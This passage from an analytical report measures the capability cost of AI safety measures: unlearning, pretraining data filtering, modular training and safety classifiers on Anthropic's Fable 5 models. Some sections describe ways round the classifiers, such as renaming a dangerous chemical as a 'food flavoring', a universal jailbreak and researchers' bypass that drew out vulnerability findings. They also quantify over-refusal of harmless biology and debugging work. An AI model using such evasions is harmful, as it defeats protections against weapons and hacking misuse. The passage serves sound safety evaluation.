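| Influence Unlearning | 71.5 | 32.0 | 70.6 |
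| Reversed training | 69.6 | 31.0 | 68.6 |
| Random labels | 67.9 | 50.2 | 73.2 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 70.8 | 43.0 | 53.4 |

*From Dolgova and Stich, in per cent.*

Influence Unlearning estimates how each deleted image affected the weights and subtracts that effect. It scored only 0.6 points below the retrained network overall, but 17.6 points below it on new pictures of couches. The network it produced also still recognised too many of the deleted images, 70.6% compared with 47.4% for the retrained network. Training on random labels preserved performance on couches, but the resulting network recognised even more of the deleted images and lost 4 points overall.

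Dolgova and Stich propose their own fix, Local Teacher Distillation. They train a small network on the remaining images that most resemble the deleted ones. The main network then learns to give the small network's answers for the deleted images, instead of random or reversed answers. This reduced the loss on couches to 6.6 points, and the results on the deleted images came much closer to those of retraining. The scores for couches vary by several points between runs, so small differences in that column mean little.

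The matched baseline is a network trained without the deleted data. It is a better standard than the original network because it separates the capability lost with the data from the capability lost to a flawed removal method. Nobody has applied it to Zephyr or Llama, because that would require retraining them from scratch without the hazardous text.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, apply the same idea to unlearning in language models. They found that the damage is concentrated near the forgotten facts, so their method, KARU, trains more often on the neighbouring examples most likely to be damaged. It also targets the few words that carry a fact. In a sentence saying that Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*, only the title needs to be forgotten. They report an improvement of up to 30.5% in forgetting over the best earlier method, with about the same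 retention of other knowledge. They focus on facts about particular people and things, and it is much harder to identify the few words that make a passage of virology dangerous.

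## Training without hazardous data from the start

If developers filter hazardous text out of the training data, the model never learns it and nobody has to remove it afterwards. Filtering also allows the cleanest measurement of lost capability. Researchers train two models from scratch with the same architecture, settings and amount of text, but leave the hazardous material out of one of them. Any difference between their scores then comes from the missing material or from chance. The effects of safety training and unlearning are harder to isolate because both add a stage of training, which can lower scores whatever the data contain.

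Chance matters because two models trained on identical data still differ slightly if they start from different random values. Researchers can measure this variation by training several models of each kind, but few have the computing power to do so. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained only one model of each kind for *Alignment Pretraining* because each 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The largest commercial models are orders of magnitude bigger.

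In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI said that public research of this kind is rare because of the cost and time involved. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the money, she said, but they keep their training details secret because of competition and copyright risks. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the training data for a model it released publicly. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that developers who mention such filtering do not say precisely what they removed or how they judged whether the filtering worked.

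### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues, who include Biderman, trained their own models with 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted the filtered ones to know nothing of the biology covered by the WMDP test. Their filter works in stages:

1. A language model lists key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology.
2. A program searches all the training data for these terms. About 91.6% of the documents contain fewer than two of them and stay in without further checks.
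3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and deletes those it judges hazardous.

For the main part of training, the researchers skipped the third stage and deleted every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents. For a shorter final part with higher-quality text, they trained one model on documents filtered by the word list alone, which removed 9.36%, and another on documents filtered by the word list and the classifier, which removed 4.96%. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The filtered models went through their smaller collection slightly more than once, so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

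The usual WMDP test was a poor measure for these models because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and the team had trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50%. They therefore dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version without options, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models did no better than guessing on that version. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, as intended, though circuit breakers lowered the score further.

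O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss outside biology. Their general tests covered physical common sense, reading, everyday situations and 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. To test harmless biology, they used MMLU questions from school and college courses but left out virology and medical genetics, because both overlap with WMDP. The omission matters because unlearning had done severe damage in virology, and these tests can't measure how much harmless virology the filtered models failed to learn.

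Standard tests probably missed much of the capability lost to filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter at 44%, so more than half of the text it flagged was not hazardous. An article about food poisoning, for example, could easily contain two of the listed terms. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect, but they expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

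Attackers with access to a model's parameters can often undo safety training or unlearning with a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted such training for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as models with other defences withstood.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to random guessing, fell by 33%, and they reported that the models kept their beneficial capabilities. An unofficial online summary of the paper gives the scores on the harmful test as 33.7% before and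 30.8% after. If guessing scores 25%, the model's margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, a drop of one third. A model this close to guessing had little dangerous knowledge to lose, so the result is weak evidence about filtering a model capable enough to be dangerous.

### Filtering single words

A filter that deletes whole documents can discard a long article on greenhouse farming because one sentence mentions *E. coli*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens, or pieces of words. Their models were too small to learn anything dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject to keep. A classifier judged each token using the text on both sides of it, since "virus" can be a medical or a computing term.

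The experiments tested two ways of filtering the chosen tokens. In both, the model isn't trained to predict them. The first method leaves them in the text, so the model still sees them, while the second replaces them with a placeholder, so it never does.

Rathi and Radford drew one trade-off curve for filtering tokens and another for filtering documents. They trained models of 521 million parameters on data with between 3% and 50% of the tokens removed, then plotted how poorly each model predicted medical text against how poorly it predicted biology text. When the two methods worsened medical prediction equally, filtering tokens worsened biology prediction less than filtering documents did. As with TRADES, a training method for image classifiers, the developer chooses a point on the curve, and a better method shifts the whole curve.

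Rathi and Radford's largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. Those trained on token-filtered data scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams and slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, with no loss in other subjects. Rathi and Radford calculated how much training an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as badly as the filtered models. It needs about one seven-thousandth of the full amount to match the strictest token filter, and about one thirtieth to match document filtering.

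The two filters also affected refusals differently. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, a serious loss that the exam scores had not revealed. The model trained with medical tokens replaced by placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

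Rathi and Radford asked the 1.8-billion-parameter models common health questions from web searches and had another language model judge the answers. Token filtering of medical content made the answers ten times less correct according to the paper's text, and up to twenty times according to a figure caption. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A real dual-use filter would cover a much narrower subject than medicine, but it would have the same effect on harmless questions within that subject.

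### Keeping the knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces one model that lacks the hazardous knowledge for every user, so a developer who also wants a version for vaccine researchers has to train a second model. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which avoids the second training run. It trains one model on all the data but controls which parameters each kind of text can change, so that the hazardous knowledge collects in a part the developer can delete.

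Shilov and colleagues refined this method. In their version, text on the chosen subject can change only a small reserved part of the network, and the model trains normally on any text the classifier is unsure about. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. Wybitul and colleagues used this kind of training in their unlearning experiment.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They compared it with two filtered models, one trained without the biology articles and the other also without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For each model, they plotted loss on biology against loss on other subjects throughout training. At any given level of general knowledge, the model with the deleted part was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also needed about 6% more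 computing to reach the same level of general knowledge.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, went further and gave each hazardous subject its own removable part. Their method, GRAM, adds several small modules to each layer of the network, next to a large core:

- On ordinary text, the core trains. Some of the time a random module is also on, so that the core learns to work with or without it.
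- On text about virology, for example, both the core and the virology module are on. The module always learns from this text, and the core learns from it only some of the time.
- After training, the developer switches on whichever modules a user may have.

If the core learns from virology text more often in the second step, the model becomes better at virology but keeps more of that knowledge after the developer switches the module off.

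Roland and colleagues measure the results with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to match the new model's loss ÷ the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 on general text means no loss, and a ratio near 0 on a removed subject means the model has hardly learned it. The first comparison of GRAM with filtering used children's stories, with four story topics as the subjects to remove. On the remaining stories, GRAM had a ratio of 0.94 and filtering 0.96. A ratio of 0.94 amounts to wasting 6% of the training, close to what Shilov and colleagues found. The loss in quality is much smaller than 6%, because the last part of training improves a model only slightly.

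They then trained models of 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text and on the removed subjects. Producing five versions of the model took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When the team labelled only half of the training data, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, because the filtered model learned from all the unlabelled hazardous text.

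### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein. The developers of two biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, kept viral data out of training to make misuse harder. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects capability by training ESM-2 at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The widest filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins, took out 4.8% of the data.

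Filtering barely changed the models' loss when predicting hidden amino acids in non-viral proteins. The largest change at any model size was 0.008. In the model with 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161.

Maiwald and colleagues compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 when the two rankings agree completely. The effect of filtering on viral proteins grew with model size. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by only 0.071 for the filtered one. For non-viral proteins, it rose by 0.232 and 0.231, respectively. On a third task, predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, the largest filtered model scored 2.8 points worse than the unfiltered one on viral proteins and 0.6 points better on the others.

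Filtering reduced capability unevenly across the viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's decline in predicting viral amino acids. This was also the family the unfiltered models predicted best. Filtering made almost no difference to performance on mutations in the influenza family. The filter would therefore deprive HIV researchers of a useful tool while doing little to stop somebody modifying influenza. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they stopped well short of the original ESM-2's training length. They expect longer training to increase the effect.

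### Adding text instead of removing it

Tice and colleagues used matched pairs of models to test a safety measure that adds text to the training data. They suspected that a model learns how an AI system behaves partly from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that deceive or seize power. They had language models write millions of documents in which an AI has a tempting chance to misbehave but acts well, and made these about 1% of the training data. They then gave the models short scenarios with one good and one bad action. The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios from textbooks that were not used to write the documents, the rates were 40% and 6%.

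| Test | No added documents | Added throughout training | Added in the last 9% | Added in the last 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam subjects | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA, factual recall | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
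| CUTE, spelling and characters | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

*Scores in per cent, from Tice and colleagues, after the models' assistant training.*

Tice and colleagues describe the effect on general capability as marginal, which is fair for most of the tests. However, the model trained on the documents throughout lost 11 points on both school science and physical common sense. Adding the documents late avoided most of the loss in science but lowered the MMLU score by 6 points. There was only one model of each kind, so the results don't show how much of this is chance. Tice and colleagues also note that the developers of their ordinary training text had tuned it to produce high scores on four of these tests, so almost any addition might lower the scores.

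If the loss is real, it is harder to justify than a filtered model's loss of medical knowledge. Filtering is meant to make a model worse at the target subject, and the developer accepts some damage to nearby subjects. Training on stories about well-behaved machines doesn't require making a model worse at school science, so any loss there has no benefit.

### Whether the results hold for larger models

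Every language model in these comparisons has at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the trends within that range favour filtering. Rathi and Radford tested sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues from 50 million to 5 billion. In both studies the loss on the removed subject grew with size, while the loss on general text stayed small. The evidence is thinnest at the top of the range, where Roland and colleagues trained each model only once. Their 5-billion-parameter GRAM model also gave an odd result for virology, the subject it was supposed to keep, and they marked their guess at the correct value on the chart.

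One proposed explanation is that a small model does fairly well on a removed subject because most of its skill is general knowledge of language, which it can learn from other text. A larger model learns more that is specific to the subject, so it loses more when the data is missing. If this is right, filtering may also harm a large model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. For example, a large unfiltered model may learn a lot of harmless virology from the documents that a filter deletes, and a large filtered model would miss it. The tests of the larger models measured mainly the removed subjects and general text, so they would not show this loss clearly.

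Protection might also weaken as models grow. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model could learn dangerous skills from the few examples that filtering misses, or from text that a user supplies. Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". Developers would then have to filter more heavily to keep the same protection, and Rathi and Radford found that heavier filtering lowers performance on everything else.

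Nobody has yet shown how training without hazardous data affects performance on the long tasks that people give to the most capable models, such as a research project. Anthropic, whose researchers helped to develop GRAM, says that it hasn't tested the method at the scale of the leading models or applied it to any Claude model. It also says that the tests measured only how well the models predict text, and that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

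### Users who need the missing knowledge

A vaccine researcher using a filtered model can supply the missing knowledge in several ways, most simply by putting it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions on hazardous biology, each with the summary of a paper that contained the answer, and the models did well. They suggest that companies could let trusted users connect a model to a database of dual-use papers. This helps with looking up facts, but an expert would want help with reasoning, which is much harder than finding an answer in a supplied paragraph.

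GRAM lets a developer switch the hazardous knowledge on for approved users. Switching on the virology module raised the model's virology performance to the ordinary model's level without changing its general performance, and this worked equally well when the other modules were on. The developer has to decide in advance which subjects get a module, and the limits of the two-model scheme proposed for unlearning apply here too.

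Users can also train the model further on the missing material. Rathi and Radford think a developer could do this fairly cheaply, because the largest gains on a subject come early in training. Maiwald and colleagues fully restored the largest protein model's ability to predict viral proteins for less than $80 of computing, with a very small loss on other proteins. This helps an HIV laboratory, which can find the sequences in public databases, but anyone else who downloads the model can do the same.

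## Deployed models with and without their blocking classifiers

A company that sells a model over the internet can leave hazardous knowledge in it and use a smaller model, called a safety classifier, to screen its inputs and outputs. Unlike refusal training and data filtering, a classifier doesn't change the main model, so the company can switch it off for one customer or loosen it later without retraining the main model.

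The matched baseline is the same model with the classifier off. Outsiders rarely get to use that version, so most measurements come from the model's developer or from testers who could reach the model only through its classifier. Anthropic has published such measurements since 2025, and in June 2026 it released one model in two versions, one with fewer classifiers.

### What it costs to run a classifier

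Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. The company trained both from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution:

1. Write down which kinds of content to allow and which to forbid. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.
2. Have Claude, the company's language model, write many requests and answers of every kind on the list.
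3. Translate some of these into other languages and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Train the classifiers on the results, together with a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor, so that they learn what to leave alone.

Anthropic then generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts. Of these, 86% worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% against the same model behind the classifiers.

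Running the model with its classifiers took 23.7% more computing than running it without them, so a company that needed 1,000 chips for the unguarded model would need about 237 more. The share of conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from people using the free and Pro versions of Claude, that is about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance.

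An earlier prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for it, meaning a single approach that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of trying, 183 people failed to find one. The later system greatly reduced both problems and matched the prototype's robustness on machine-written attacks, but the 3,000 hours of attempts were made against the prototype. In a public demonstration in February 2025, four people got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer counted, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

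Some of the attacks worked because the two classifiers read their texts separately. An attacker could tell the model to call a dangerous chemical a "food flavoring", and the classifier for answers would see only a text about food. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the replacement, which dates from January 2026. A single classifier now reads the request and the answer together. This cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half, but it also raised computing by 50%, so the company put a cheaper check before it:

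1. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations that the main model calculates anyway, scores every exchange.
2. If the score looks suspicious, the system passes the exchange to the larger classifier, which makes the final judgement together with a probe.

The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone, because each one leads only to a closer look. It also takes almost no compute to run. Zou and colleagues had tried a similar classifier on activations as an alternative to their circuit breakers.

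| | 2025 system | January 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing, as a share of what the main model uses | 23.7% | about 1%, if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0 |
| Harmless requests refused because of the system | 0.38%, from a sample of 5,000 conversations | 0.05%, from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

*From Anthropic's two posts.*

The figures in each row aren't exactly comparable. Opus is Anthropic's larger line of models, so a classifier of a given size adds proportionally less computing to it. The early refusal figure was also too uncertain to be a precise baseline. Still, the added computing and refusals fell too much for these differences to explain the whole drop, and protection seems to have improved at the same time. In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk weakness and no universal jailbreak.

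Someone who gets around the classifiers may end up with a much weaker model. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut the model's score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 74% to as low as 32%, though others did less damage.

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, one harmless query in 2,000 is wrongly refused. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would be wrongly refused about once every hundred days if everyone ran the same risk. The risk was uneven, however, because the classifiers of this period covered a narrow set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A person asking for recipes or help with a spreadsheet had almost no risk of being refused.

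### Fable 5 and its less restricted twin

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, went to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier detects such a request, the company's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user is told. Earlier systems refused such requests outright.

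The classifiers covered far more than before because the model could do more. Anthropic had it predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell, a step in designing the modified viruses that deliver gene therapies. It beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. The same skill could help design a dangerous virus, and the company couldn't yet reliably tell the two uses apart, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called the company "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, and said that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model.

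Anthropic's early data on Fable 5 showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. Anthropic later wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had released the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". Both statements can be true, since biology is a small part of what people ask about.

At first, users couldn't tell when some safeguards had acted. Two days after the launch, Willison (2026), a software developer, posted Anthropic's apology on his blog. The company had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and ship them quickly, with very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised a visible fallback. The change mattered to testers as well as customers, because outsiders can measure how much capability a safeguard removes only if they can see when it acts.

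### What the first outside tests found

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected results from several testers. Most of them used the API, through which programs send requests to the model. Blocked requests were refused there unless the tester had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically, and testers using its programming tool, Claude Code, had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

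Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. It counted the answers from Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 ranked first with a score of 64.9, 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and still got the highest score yet recorded, 53%.

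Vals AI, another testing company, scored the model twice, once with the answers from Opus 4.8 and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's overall index from 75.14% to 74.92%. It lowered the GPQA score from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved the model from second place to 94th on that test.

On GPQA, a programmer who leaves the fallback off would get 55.56%, while anyone using Anthropic's apps would get something close to 93.18%. The 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The capability loss with the fallback on is the gap between 93.18% and the score of the same model with no classifier. No outsider could measure that score because Mythos 5 wasn't public, but it can't exceed 100%, so the loss is at most 6.8 points.

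Opus 4.8 does well enough on GPQA that switching to it from Fable 5 made little visible difference to the score, but the switch matters more on harder work. Agents' Last Exam tests long tasks whose results a program can check, and its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them, sometimes changing models in the middle of a task. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work, the pass rate was 17.6%. Over the whole exam, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%. Combining 22.8% and 17.6% in the proportion 65 to 35 gives 21.0% rather than 22.0%, so the evaluators must have counted the diverted tasks in more than one way. The diverted tasks may also have been harder than the rest, which would lower the 17.6% pass rate regardless of the switch.

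Safety measures can also discourage people from using a model. Anthropic requires everyone who uses Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to put its private questions through the model on those terms. A company with confidential documents might make the same decision, and benchmark scores would not reflect that lost use.

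### Why the average and the single field disagree

With the fallback on, the loss on any collection of tasks is

average loss = share of tasks diverted × gap between the two models on those tasks

Few tasks in a general index touch on biology or security, so the share of diverted tasks is small. A test like GPQA can have a large share of diverted tasks and still show little loss, because the performance gap is small. The loss is large only when both the share of diverted tasks and the performance gap are large.

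Nearly all of a particular person's sessions can fall back to Opus 4.8, even if few sessions do overall. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. If biologists account for 2% of sessions, and all of those sessions but no others fall back, Anthropic could truthfully report that 98% of sessions were unaffected, even though every biologist paid for Fable 5 and received Opus 4.8. The average score similarly obscured Zephyr's collapse in virology after unlearning.

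The share of requests diverted is probably smaller than the share of sessions, because a session counts as affected if even one of its requests falls back. But long technical tasks give a classifier more chances to fire. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reported on Anthropic's technical documentation for the model, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Terminal-Bench tests models on command-line tasks, where ordinary administration can look like hacking. Fable 5 still trailed Mythos 5 only slightly on almost all the coding tests.

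Anthropic published the 95% figure for sessions without a fallback in its launch announcement, before the public had used the model. That share could change as users adapt. For example, a biologist who learns that Fable 5 hands her questions to a fallback model may stop asking them, which would raise the share even though nothing had improved for her.

### A stricter classifier in July

The best before-and-after test of a classifier was unplanned. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed the controls because Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Fable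 5 returned on 1 July, after the controls ended, with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Mercor, which supplies AI laboratories with training data from experts, tested the model in June and again in July. Its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports on two groups of software tasks. In integration tasks, the model has to build something that works with other software. In observability tasks, it has to find a fault from the records a running system produces.

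| Mercor's tests of Fable 5 | June | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: integration | 61.33 | 59.33 | −2.0 |
| Software: observability (debugging) | 69.67 | 50.33 | −19.3 |
| Software: both groups | 65.5 | 54.8 | −10.7 |
| Professional services | 43.6 | 43.3 | −0.3 |

*Percentage of tasks passed at the first attempt, from Mercor. The June figure for both groups is the average of the two rows above it; Mercor gives the fall as roughly 10 points.*

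Debugging accounted for nine tenths of the loss. A person tracing the cause of a crash reads logs and looks for weak points, as an attacker does, so a classifier trained to stop the search for vulnerabilities could easily block debugging by mistake. In professional services (law, banking and consulting), the model solved 246 of 480 tasks in June and 243 in July, a difference well within chance.

This comparison is better than most because the underlying model and the tests were the same. But Mercor didn't test the model without a classifier, so the figures show only the performance lost to the extra strictness, on top of any loss the June classifier already caused. Mercor also sells to the industry it tests, which is a reason for some caution, although a result showing a popular product getting worse doesn't look like marketing.

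Anthropic's account suggests that the extra strictness added little safety. The company found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. It said the technique reached into its "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose so that a harmful request has to look very innocent to get through and a small jailbreak unlocks only harmless behaviour. Anthropic has an interest in playing down a breach of its safeguards. But if it was right, the stricter blocking lowered performance on software tasks by about 11 points, mostly in debugging, to stop a technique that gave attackers no new capability.

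The safety margin also blocks many harmless requests by design. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier release, knowing that it would block more of them. The margin is a setting that the developer chooses, like the weight in TRADES.

### Loosening and improving the classifiers

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork would mostly stay with Fable 5, and clinical staff would get more help from it. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 wasn't yet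 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The meaning of the 85% figure changed as it was repeated. In August it was the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version in September, applies it to harmless requests about "elementary biology and medical questions". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported it as 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. A working virologist who read only the Axios report would expect a great improvement and find almost none, because most of her requests were not among those the update let through.

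The same September announcement reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for Claude Code users than under the earlier safeguards on Fable 5. Elsewhere it gives 60% as the fall in wrongly blocked requests, which is a different quantity. Anthropic attributed part of the fall to allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. The model still hands over requests to write exploits, scan compiled programs or run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. In June, the Amazon researchers had got the model to find vulnerabilities, which the July classifier was built to stop.

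So the reduction came partly from telling harmless requests apart from dangerous ones more accurately and partly from giving up some of the protection. Anthropic hasn't published how much came from each. The policy change may well have been sensible, since defenders need to find vulnerabilities before attackers do and weaker models could already help find them.

The next version followed on 9 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on its own products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these were the only two kinds, about three quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 were for cybersecurity.

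Taken together, the announced reductions imply that cybersecurity blocks in November were about 16% of their summer level (0.4 × 0.4), and biology blocks about 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.6). These figures are rough because the announcements use different measures and all come from the company. Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, meaning as hard to get past, but a classifier can be equally hard to get past while covering a narrower range of content.

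### Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks removed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. This time the company published scores for both on one test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, so the safeguards lowered the score by 5.1 points. Vellum, a software company, attributes the gap to tasks where "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". If so, the loss with the finished safeguards may be smaller. Mythos 5.1 also has some safeguards, so it is not quite a matched baseline.

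The rest of the company's table scores blocked tasks in two ways. On a test of using ordinary computer programs, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored zero on any task where a safeguard stepped in. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, this rule applied only to Fable 5. Fable 5.1's higher score on that test, 31.4% compared with 17.1%, therefore reflects both a better model and more lenient scoring. On most of the other tests, an Opus model finished the blocked tasks and its work counted towards Fable's score.

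Vals AI again gave both scores, in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). It used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks.

| Test | Fallback answers counted | Fallback tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87 | 66.85 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 85.02 | 79.03 |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29 | 54.33 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67 | 5.83 |
| SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 |

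*From Vals AI, in per cent.*

Even scores on the legal tests fell by about a point, so a classifier must have flagged a few questions about law as dangerous. Vals AI's index seems to have changed since June, so the 67.87% here doesn't mean that Fable 5.1 was worse than Fable 5.

The effect is largest on SRE Bench (SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running), where a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The two percentages correspond to 60 solved tasks when fallback successes are counted and 28 when they are not. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), while 32 of the 195 tasks with a fallback were solved (16%). This gap is an upper estimate of how much the switch lowers the success rate, because the classifiers may have picked out the harder tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 16 of the 23 tasks with a fallback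 still succeeded.

The classifiers reduced performance most on SRE Bench and Mercor's observability tasks, in which the model investigates something that has gone wrong in a running system. Programmers writing new features would have noticed a much smaller effect.

In *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Vals AI had also found that the June version's refusals were concentrated in a few tests: Terminal-Bench, GPQA, and the general exams MMLU Pro and MMMU. In that testing, Fable 5 led every coding benchmark for which Vals AI had a score.

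### The loss beside the lead

A customer choosing between models mainly wants to know whether the version of Fable on sale is still better than the alternatives. Three tests allow this comparison.

| | Fable 5, Mercor's software tasks, July | Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0, September | Fable 5.2, Terminal-Bench-Science, November |
|---|---|---|---|
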